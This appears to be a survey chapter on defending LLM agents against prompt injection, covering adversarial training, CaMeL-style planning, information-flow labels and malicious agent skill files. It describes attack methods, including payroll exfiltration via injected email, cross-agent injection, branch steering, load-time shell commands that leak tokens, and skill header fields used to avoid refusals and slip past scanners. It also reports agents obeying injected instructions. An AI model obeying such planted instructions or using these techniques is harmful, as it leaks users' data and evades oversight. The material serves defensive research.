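Nasr and colleagues point out that, in image recognition, training on attacks has produced real robustness only when it optimises new attacks against the model as the model learns. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, called adversarial training, to prompt injection. For each training input, a language model refines candidate injections against the current version of the defended model, and training uses the strongest of 240 candidates.

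They also changed the loss. DPO compares the model with its undefended predecessor on the injected input, where the predecessor tends to obey the attacker. Chen and colleagues asked what an ideal model would do instead. It should respond to an injected input as if the injection were absent, and to a clean input as the undefended model does. Together the two requirements give

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})=\pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

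The ideal model does not exist, but the right side of the equation can be computed during training because the researchers made each injected input from a clean one. SecPO uses that value in place of the reference term in the DPO loss.

For any one example, the gradient of SecPO's loss points in the same direction as that of DPO's and differs only in size. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the injection shifts the undefended model's log-odds towards the insecure answer. At the start of training, DPO gives every example a weight of $\sigma(0)=0.5$, while SecPO gives it $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, so SecPO puts the most weight on examples where the injection shifted the undefended model most. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=20$, the SecPO weight is $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88.

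The main experiments tested Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo, using the search attack of Nasr and colleagues with up to 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks with SecPO and adversarial training, and on 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign. The worst rates across three adaptive attacks were 13.3% and 94.0% respectively. Adversarial training lowered the rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO. The model showed no noticeable drop in ability on nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics.

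This is the strongest published evidence that training can make an open model resist adaptive injections, but it needs outside confirmation. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign all did much better in their designers' first tests than in later ones. The main test attack also resembles the training attacks, because in both a language model improves injections step by step. The threat model assumes that the attacker lacks the model's weights, yet the researchers have released them. The researchers argue that gradient-based attacks produce unreadable text that a simple classifier can catch, and they also report some improvement against GCG, one such attack.

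Even if the 8.8% figure is accurate, a persistent attacker succeeds on about one task in eleven. That rate is a large improvement for an assistant that summarises mail, but it is still too high for the model to be the only control on whether payroll figures leave the company.

### What the training costs, and who can use it

How much ability a model loses depends more on the details of its training than on the goal of separation. Zverev and colleagues' fine-tuned models lost nearly 18 points of utility and SecAlign made a 70B agent nearly useless, while Meta-SecAlign lowered the same model's scores by at most 2.7 points on any of eight benchmarks. Meta-SecAlign also improved the model's handling of text that only looks like an instruction. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, the model succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% without the defence. An assistant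 that summarises requests from colleagues needs this ability.

These methods do not cover cases where a user tells the assistant to do what a colleague's email asks, which the *SecPO* paper excludes from its definition of the problem. A model that has learned to ignore every instruction in the data may fail at such a request. The application could ask the user to approve the colleague's request and then resend it as user text, but this adds a step.

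A more serious limit is that customers of a hosted service typically cannot apply these defences themselves. All of the defences require changing the model's weights, and segment embeddings, ASIDE and position identifiers also require control over how the server feeds tokens to the model. Customers can usually send only messages with roles, so the most they can do is put untrusted text in the tool role and rely on whatever training the provider has done.

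The *Meta-SecAlign* paper tested closed models in this way, with a dummy tool that returned the untrusted text:

| Model | Stray harmless instruction obeyed | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, Llama-3.3-70B | 4.0% | 1.9% | 84.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 2.3% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

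GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often obeyed harmless instructions in tool text but rarely carried out the attacks in AgentDojo. Their providers may have trained them more to refuse suspicious actions than to ignore instructions in tool text. If so, an injection that looks harmless would be more likely to succeed. All the attacks in the table were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model. The providers' other safeguards may also have helped block attacks, so the figures do not isolate the effect of training.

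Developers can run a model with published defensive training locally. Meta has released 8B and 70B versions of Meta-SecAlign under commercial licences, and they cost no more to run than the original models. On AgentDojo, the 70B model completes about as many tasks as GPT-5. It does far worse on difficult science questions, but that may be acceptable for a task like sorting mail.

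## Designs that keep untrusted text from the deciding model

Even after defensive training, the model that chooses the tool calls reads emails from strangers. In a stricter design, that model never receives the emails. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads them instead.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, stores untrusted text in variables and passes only the variables' names to the privileged model.

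Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller saves the text as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarise VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and saves the reply as VAR2. The privileged model writes a message containing the name VAR2, and the controller replaces that name with the summary when it shows the message to the user.

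If $q$ is the user's request and $v$ the list of variable names, the privileged model chooses its next action $a$ with probability

$$p(a\mid q,v),$$

and the text of the email appears nowhere in this expression. Two emails with different wording therefore lead to the same tool calls, while the summary can still differ. Composition code alone could not achieve this, because it gave a single model both jobs.

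The argument assumes that the controller never passes untrusted text to the deciding model and that the user's request contains only the user's own words. A user who pastes in a stranger's paragraph breaks the second assumption. The quarantined model's output can also be used to attack the user directly, for example through a summary that persuades them to copy private data into a website. If that output can include images, displaying one can send data to the attacker in the image's address, so the controller has to restrict links and images too.

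Willison gave no measurements. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use. He allowed one exception to the separation, when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the reply is one of them before passing it on.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the mail arrives

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identifies a weakness in the two-model pattern. The quarantined model cannot call a tool, but the values it extracts can become a tool's arguments. The paper's system, CaMeL, adds a program and a set of checks to this pattern, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a complete plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter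 then runs the plan and calls the quarantined model whenever the plan needs a value from untrusted text.

For the question "Does anything in today's mail need an answer?", the plan might be:

```
mail = read_inbox("today")
answer = ask_quarantined("Which of these emails need a reply?", mail)
show_user(answer)
```

The stranger's request to forward the payroll mail reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows the request, no mail goes out, because the plan contains no call that sends mail. The attacker can still make the answer wrong, for instance by getting the quarantined model to report that nothing needs a reply.

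Now suppose the user asks the assistant to send the March payroll figures to the company's accountant, whose address is in today's mail. The plan becomes:

```
mail = read_inbox("today")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", mail)
figures = find_attachment("March payroll")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=figures)
```

This time the stranger writes that the accountant has a new address and gives their own. The email contains a false statement but no instruction, and the plan runs as written with the wrong address.

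CaMeL's other component is meant to catch this. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Here `address` came from an inbox that anyone can write to, so a policy that lets payroll figures go only to known recipients would block the call or ask the user. If the policy accepts any address the plan produces, the figures still go to the stranger.

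*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the guarantee that an agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select a branch that the plan already contains but cannot add a new one. The guarantee holds because the plan exists before the agent reads any untrusted data, but it also requires a correct interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes Python as a poor basis for an interpreter because features such as exceptions can redirect a program, and recommends a language designed for security instead.

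*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *ToolFence* (2026) later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt. Planning is also harder, because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool output it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can read the output before deciding how to use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format before the agents performed reasonably.

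### When one agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator delegates to a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

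The orchestrator and the database agent wrote the same plans with and without the attack. But the orchestrator's plan inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to email the outside address. This resembles the case of the two GPT-5.5 coding agents that He and colleagues described.

The researchers also prove that the problem arises whenever agents form a tree, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result when calling another. If the agent with that tool has an agent below it, some user request will make it put the tool's result into the lower agent's instructions. If it has only an agent above it, it can return the result to that agent, which can use it in a second instruction. In both cases, untrusted data can shape a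 plan. The proof shows that such a route exists, but not how often an attack along it will succeed.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the message but handles the variables only by name. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. This resembles a parameterised database query, and the separation holds because a program enforces it.

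To test the repair, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacked cases per model and design:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

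Every attack that got past individual CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions. The agents had no policies on tool arguments, so control-flow integrity alone explains the fall in attack success. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, which suggests that these fixed attacks are now too weak to test the strongest models well.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered success by another 3.2 points across all five models and 0.85 points for those two. Peters-Gill and colleagues infer from the smaller losses that more capable models will adapt better to planning without seeing the data.

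### Passing only restricted types

Some decisions require information from the untrusted text. For example, an assistant that negotiates a meeting by email has to know which times the other person proposed. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass information to the privileged one only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, or choices from a list the developer wrote. This extends the two-model pattern's exception for fixed categories.

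Free text must not cross because it can contain an instruction. A summary is no safer than the original email, since a deceived quarantined model might write a summary that repeats the stranger's request in its own words. A restricted field gives the attacker far less room. If a field has $n$ possible values, it carries at most

$$\log_2 n$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit for a yes-or-no value and 6 bits for a choice among 64 time slots. A long array of small numbers could still spell out a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of arrays. A single number of unlimited size could do the same if the privileged model decoded it, so a developer should also limit the range.

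The three agents include a shopping agent and a calendar agent. The shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review and uses the medians. The calendar agent receives a list of time slots, and the meeting's description goes into the calendar as a variable that the privileged model never reads.

The bug-fixing agent needs more. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns a category, the numbers of the relevant files, and line ranges. A planner that has not read the report uses these to write three repair plans. A judge that has read it then returns only the number of the best plan, which carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. The results were:

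| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Each agent faced a single fixed injection, so the zero attack success rates show only that the code worked as designed. The evidence for security is the argument about data types. The task completion rates are more informative. Restricting the types did not lower completion where the decision depended on a score or a time, but it did for the agent that handled bug reports, because a bug report's value lies largely in its explanation, which the restricted types cannot carry. Choosing the fields for that agent also took much trial and error.

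The argument does not rule out false values. An attacker who gets the quarantined model to return a false value can send the bug-fixing agent to the wrong file, and an attacker who writes enough reviews can move the median. Jacob and colleagues accept this limit and treat such false values as a separate problem from prompt injection. For the email assistant, a false yes or no can be as harmful as an injected instruction if a payment or a deletion depends on it.

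### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planner, the counterpart of the privileged model, chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing the whole plan first. The planner is allowed to read untrusted text, but doing so limits what it can do afterwards.

Each piece of data has two labels. An integrity label says whether it is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent derives new data from two pieces with integrity labels $i_1,i_2$ and reader lists $R_1,R_2$, the result gets the stricter of each:

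$$(i_1,R_1)\sqcup(i_2,R_2)=(i_1\sqcup i_2,\;R_1\cap R_2),\qquad \mathbf{T}\sqcup\mathbf{U}=\mathbf{U}.$$

Suppose the user and the finance team may read the payroll mail, and the user and a manager may read a project note. Then only the user may read a summary of both.

If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's current context, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model process it, or open it. Opening it puts the text into the planner's context, and everything the planner decides after that is untrusted. Before each tool call, fixed code applies the policy. In the basic version, an action with consequences requires a trusted context, and a message may go only to people allowed to read its contents.

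Suppose the user asks the email assistant to check today's mail for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model first answers yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. The label marks the answer as untrusted but only a single bit, so a policy can allow the planner to continue. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. A stranger could add a bogus meeting but could not make the planner forward the payroll mail.

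Costa and colleagues prove that tracking labels can enforce explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps and let $g$ be its combined effect on the stored data. If two versions of the data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, agree on everything public, then they still agree on everything public afterwards:

$$d_1=_{\mathbf{L}}d_2\;\Rightarrow\;g(d_1)=_{\mathbf{L}}g(d_2).$$

Here $=_{\mathbf{L}}$ means that the public parts are equal, so the steps cannot copy a secret into a public place. But the theorem does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If the assistant emails a customer only when the payroll exceeds a certain sum, the email reveals something about the payroll. The researchers chose this weaker property because the stronger one would practically forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. The formal model also does not cover leaks through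 timing.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed with no attack and the number of injections that succeeded in separate attacked runs were:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
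| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The injection counts exclude cases that the researchers judged by hand to be harmless or wrongly scored. Hiding text in variables stopped most attacks, but the guarantee comes from the checks, because a planner without them can read a variable and follow instructions hidden in it. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary planner in every environment except travel. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate there from 41% to 68%.

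The zeros also depend on how the fields were labelled. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so every attack in the test was correctly labelled. A developer has no such list of attacks to work from. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent considered a large amount suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because it treated amounts as trusted, even though whoever sends a payment chooses its amount.

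### False data that selects a branch

An attacker can also use a false statement to choose between actions that the plan already allows. Suppose the assistant plans to delete tomorrow's meeting from the calendar if an email says it is cancelled. A stranger can then get the meeting deleted by writing that it is cancelled, without giving any instruction. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*.

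An attacker's ability to choose which branch of a plan runs matters most for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has no access to the screen, so its plan must cover pop-ups, failed clicks and different page layouts. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, plans for such agents had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. If an attacker puts a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the branch that dismisses cookie notices will click it and take the agent to the attacker's site. A policy on tool arguments does little to prevent this, because a click at the same coordinates may close a notice or confirm a payment. Even without such policies, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

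*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes COBRA, a system that limits what each branch of the plan can do. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planner lists the websites, tools and field values that each branch may use. If a critical value is missing from the request and the plan names no reliable source for it, COBRA asks the user. Programs at the network boundary then check what each click or tool call would send.

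On 74 attacks that all the agents could face, an ordinary agent failed in 94.4% of cases and a plain two-model design in 89.5%, so a fixed plan alone hardly protects against false data. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and kept 97% of the two-model design's performance on harmless tasks. Its perfect score is weaker evidence, because an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke a limit in force at that moment, and COBRA is designed to block such actions. If the planner sets a limit too loosely, an attack that does harm within it does not count as successful. Four other published benchmarks contain 1,312 attacks, of which the researchers consider 1,259 within COBRA's scope. COBRA stopped all 1,259, and the agent completed 79% of the tasks under attack.

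### Tasks that are written in the mail

If a user tells the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email asks, no planner can write the steps in advance, because the email contains them. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-dependent, meaning that no single sequence of tool calls and final answer works for everything the data might contain. They classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks this way, compared with 10% in travel, 43% in Slack and 44% in banking. The benchmark's designers invented these tasks, so the low workspace figure does not show that such requests are rare in a real office.

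Other agents face this problem constantly. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, point out that a coding agent cannot ignore error messages from other people's software without losing its ability to debug. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) replies to the general objection with ten case studies and argues that developers can often get meaningful security without restricting an agent too much. For the email assistant, a developer could offer a fixed menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or drafting a reply, and let the quarantined model pick from it. The user would still have to deal with any request from a colleague that the menu doesn't cover.

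### Approvals and policies

When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the system usually asks the user to approve it. In 2023 Willison predicted that people would soon click "OK" on everything. The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, lists user fatigue and the work of writing and maintaining policies among the reasons that prompt injection is not fully solved.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that labels reduce how often an agent must ask for approval. Many real agents ask before every action with consequences, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action fails a policy check. They also argue that earlier comparisons exaggerated the drawbacks of these defences, because they compared protected agents that could not ask for approval with unprotected agents that had no such restriction.

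Prudentia's developers counted the approvals each agent needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 per run of the benchmark, the same agent with labels needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Prudentia also gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

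Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement makes the whole email trusted, so if a stranger has hidden an eleventh task that the user overlooks, the assistant can carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues could not detect this in their experiment because they assumed that people would stop every malicious action. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

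A policy can also fail without anyone clicking anything. Suppose it allows payroll figures to go to anyone in the user's address book, and the mail program automatically adds every sender to that book. A stranger can then become an approved recipient by sending one email, and the interpreter will allow the payroll figures to be sent to them.

All these designs also depend on the text that the privileged model does read. FIDES and CaMeL assume that the system prompt and tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the stranger wrote the expenses skill or changed the settings file, their instruction would enter the plan at the start with a trusted label. A rule about who may read the payroll figures could still stop that email, but control-flow integrity would not, because the agent would be following its plan.

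## Skill files: benchmarks and surveys of hijacking

If the expenses skill contains an instruction to copy every receipt to an outside address, the application cannot treat that instruction as data, because the user installed the skill for the email assistant to follow.

### How an agent finds and loads a skill

A skill is a folder that contains a `SKILL.md` file and often scripts and reference documents. The file's header has fields such as the skill's name and description, and its body holds the instructions. Anthropic published the format as an open standard. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI have adopted the same pattern as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

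*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that, at the start of a session, the application puts the name, location and description of each installed skill into the system prompt. The model then opens the body of a skill only if it judges the skill relevant to the user's request. As Anthropic points out, this means long reference material takes up almost no context until the agent needs it.

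The description and the body therefore reach the model in different places. The description is system text from the first turn, even if the agent never uses the skill. In Claude Code, the body enters the conversation as one message and stays there for the session, according to a digest of Anthropic's documentation posted on the skill directory SkillsMP. When the application shortens a long conversation, it reattaches the most recently used skills, up to 5,000 tokens each. According to The Hacker News (2026), a loaded skill has roughly the authority of a user prompt. An agent that opened the file with its ordinary file-reading tool would receive the same text as a tool result.

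The description is the worse placed of the two under the condition that no source should receive a role above its authority. Although it may be only one sentence long, a stranger wrote it, and it appears beside the developer's rules.

A user may also have skills that they never chose to install. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) lists where Claude Code looks for skills: the organisation's managed settings, the user's personal folder, the current project and any enabled plugins. If two skills share a name, the organisation's version overrides the personal one, and the personal one overrides the project's. A project skill can avoid being overridden by using a different name. Claude Code also loads skills from nested folders and from extra directories that the user adds for reference. A developer who downloads someone else's code and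 accepts the first-use warning may therefore load that person's skills as well.

### Good and bad instructions in the same file

Most of the defences covered so far depend on telling instructions from data. Schmotz and colleagues argue that this does not help with skills, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions and the agent has to decide which of them are bad. Planning everything before reading untrusted text does not help either, since the agent has to read the skill to know what steps to plan.

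Many instructions are also harmless in one company and harmful in another. In one of the benchmark's cases, a skill for editing presentations contains an instruction to upload a backup of each changed file to a central server. This is a sensible practice if the server belongs to the company, but document theft if it belongs to the skill's author. The wording is the same either way, so the agent needs to know who owns the server.

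*SKILL-INJECT* inserts 30 obvious injections and 41 contextual ones into 23 skills. Obvious injections are instructions to do things no user would want, such as deleting the file system or sending phishing emails to every contact. Contextual injections resemble the backup request. Pairing the injections with user tasks gives 202 test cases, 76 obvious and 126 contextual.

For each contextual injection, the researchers wrote two alternative rules for the system prompt, one authorising the action and one forbidding it. An agent that carries out the action under the authorising rule is behaving correctly. In a third condition the system prompt has neither rule, and the researchers regard an agent that complies as incautious but not clearly wrong.

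With no rule, agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the contextual injections. A rule forbidding the action lowered the rate on most models but did not bring it close to zero. For GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Claude Opus 4.5 together, the average was 46.8% with no rule, 26.1% when the rule forbade the action and 43.1% when the rule authorised it. An ideal agent would score 0% under the prohibition and 100% under the authorisation. The average for these three models differed by only 17 points between the two rules, so they made little use of the information in them. The slight fall under the authorisation suggests that mentioning a suspicious action can make a model less likely to perform it, even when the rule permits it.

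### What repeated attempts add

The obvious injections need no such context. The table shows the share of them that each agent carried out in a single run, and the share that succeeded at least once over several runs. For the middle column, the researchers moved the injection to five different lines of the same skill file. For the last column, they also varied the skill and the user's task.

| Model | Single run | Any of five positions | Any run, with skill and task also varied |
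|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 19.4% |

The columns use different sets of injections and different judging models, so only large differences between them mean much. Even so, repetition seems to help the attacker less than one might expect. If five attempts against GPT-5.2-Codex each had an independent 42.7% chance, at least one would succeed with probability

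$$1-(1-0.427)^5\approx 0.94,$$

while the measured figure is 61.1%. The likely reason is that a model accepts some injections wherever they stand in the file and refuses others everywhere. Changing the user's task made no significant difference, and the position in the file mattered more.

Agents carried out more injections when the harmful part was hidden in a script than when the skill's text stated it openly. The rates were 71.8% and 53.8% for contextual injections, and 62.8% and 53.7% for obvious ones. The paper's table does not support the average gain of over 30 points given in its text. In many cases the model ran the script without reading it. Adding one sentence to the skill's description also helped the attacker, raising the average rate by 14.1 points according to the paper's table and by 10.6 according to its text. Either figure is consistent with the concern about placing a stranger's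 description in the system prompt.

Schmotz and colleagues call their attacks simple and expect an attacker who tailors an injection to one model and task to do much better. Jia and colleagues tested this. They first ran existing public malicious skills on four agents. Most of the harmful instructions failed, because the agent either refused them or ignored them and carried on with the task. The researchers then built a program that revises a poisoned skill after each failed attempt until the harmful instruction looks like part of the skill's normal work. These skills succeeded far more often. An agent's refusal of a crude malicious skill is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a careful one.

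### A second model that edits the skill

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from *SKILL-INJECT* to test a defence in which a guardian model cleans a skill before the agent reads it. A static guardian rewrites all the files before the session starts. A dynamic guardian answers each request for a skill file during the session with a cleaned version. In both designs, the guardian was the same model as the agent.

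On 139 test cases, the attack success rates were:

| Agent's model | No guardian | Dynamic guardian | Static guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Task completion rose slightly on Claude and fell by four to seven points on the other two. For comparison, adding 48 security rules to Claude's system prompt lowered the attack success rate only to 26.6%. A prompt that named the exact attack in advance, which no real defender could write, lowered it to 23.0%. The same model was better at removing an injection as an editor than at resisting it as an agent, perhaps because the editor has no task to finish.

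The guardian is still a language model making a judgement, and rewording the skills made it less effective. Fujinuma and colleagues translated the skills into Spanish and Japanese and had a program search for three other ways of presenting the same instructions. They tested these versions on 43 cases chosen for their vulnerability. At least one version succeeded in 81.4% of them with no guardian, 39.5% with the static one and 18.6% with the dynamic one. The program searched against an unguarded agent. An attacker who searched against the guardian itself would probably do better, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defences.

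Cleaning also removes useful text. The static guardian deleted all 150 supporting documents and merged their content into the main files, and the presentation skill lost about half of its material. The guardian also has no information about the user's task or, in these tests, about which servers the company owns. Every injected instruction in the experiment counted as an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often a guardian would remove an unusual step that the company had approved. Schmotz and colleagues found that models that screen skills before installation do poorly on such approved steps. Most correctly passed ordinary skills and flagged injected ones, but still rejected the injected ones when a rule authorised the action.

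### Commands that run before the model reads anything

All of these defences assume that a model reads the skill before anything in it runs. Claude Code's dynamic context feature does not meet this assumption. A skill's author can write a shell command into the file, and when the skill loads, the application runs the command and replaces it with its output before passing the text to the model. A skill for reviewing code changes can use this to include the latest changes.

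Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this with Clawsights, a skill it had found in public. The skill offered Claude Code users a ranking of their usage, but contained instructions for the agent to send the user's GitHub access token, which can give access to private code, to the ranking's server. Datadog redirected the upload to its own server and tried the skill on Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused. Datadog then moved the theft into commands that the application runs when it loads the skill. Opus again said it would not run the skill, but the application had already sent the token.

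This has to be fixed in the loader rather than the model, because the commands run before the model makes its decision. Anthropic provides a setting, `disableSkillShellExecution`, that switches off such commands for skills from users, projects, plugins and added directories. According to the SkillsMP digest, skills that come with Claude Code or from the organisation's managed settings can still run them. This distinction is reasonable because it depends on the skill's source and not its text, but an administrator has to know about the setting and turn it on.

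The unmodified version of Clawsights also shows that a model's refusal can be unreliable. In later tests, the newer Opus 4.7 consistently ran the skill without detecting the theft. Datadog warns against treating this as a fixed property of either model version.

### Header fields that change permissions and visibility

*MalSkillBench* (2026) distinguishes between malicious content in a skill's metadata, its written instructions and its scripts. Even the metadata can be dangerous, because some header fields in Claude Code are settings that the application itself applies.

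In *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?* (2026), Kieran Evans of the security company HiddenLayer reports tests of several skill-file fields. The `allowed-tools` field can approve a tool in advance, so that the agent uses it without asking the user as it normally would. Another field removes the skill from the menu that users see, and a third tells the model when to load the skill. The menu displays a skill's name and description, and an instruction placed in a different field reached the model without appearing there. Two popular registries also hid these extra fields unless a visitor opened the raw file.

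A skill's header fields can set which model runs it and at what level of effort. When Claude objected to instructions in Evans's test skills, he used these fields to select a smaller, less capable model and a lower level of effort, and had no further refusals. The same fields can also waste money: summarising one web page cost $0.0274 with the small model at low effort and $0.1451 with a large one at high effort. Evans also got a skill to write into the project's stored memory without a permission request, which let the instruction persist beyond the skill.

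With header fields, unlike with load-time commands, the model still reads the instructions and might refuse. But the user gets no chance to refuse, because the application never asks. In the email assistant, a rule about asking before sending mail outside the company would give little protection if the expenses skill could approve the sending function for itself.

Not all of the vendors' changes have reduced the risk. Evans notes that earlier researchers found Claude Code still asked for permission when a skill listed a tool in `allowed-tools`, and infers that this has since changed. Registries have responded to malicious skills mainly by adding scanners. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), Trail of Bits reports getting malicious skills past the scanners of two large registries and one from Cisco. It concludes that no scanner can reliably detect such skills, because an attacker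 can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

### What surveys of registries have found

In May 2026, ClawHub, a skill registry for the OpenClaw agent, had about 64,000 skills, and LobeHub had 288,000. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found that their metadata is adequate for loading them but "governance-poor". Skills that reuse other skills also bring in many undeclared software packages.

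Estimates of how many skills are malicious depend on who counts and what they count. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk, examined 3,984 skills, found critical security issues in 13.4%, and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Even if each payload was in a separate skill, under 2% of the skills contained one. Other estimates run as high as 47%, but they include skills with security flaws as well as malicious ones. For example, a badly written skill that exposes a password is a problem, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

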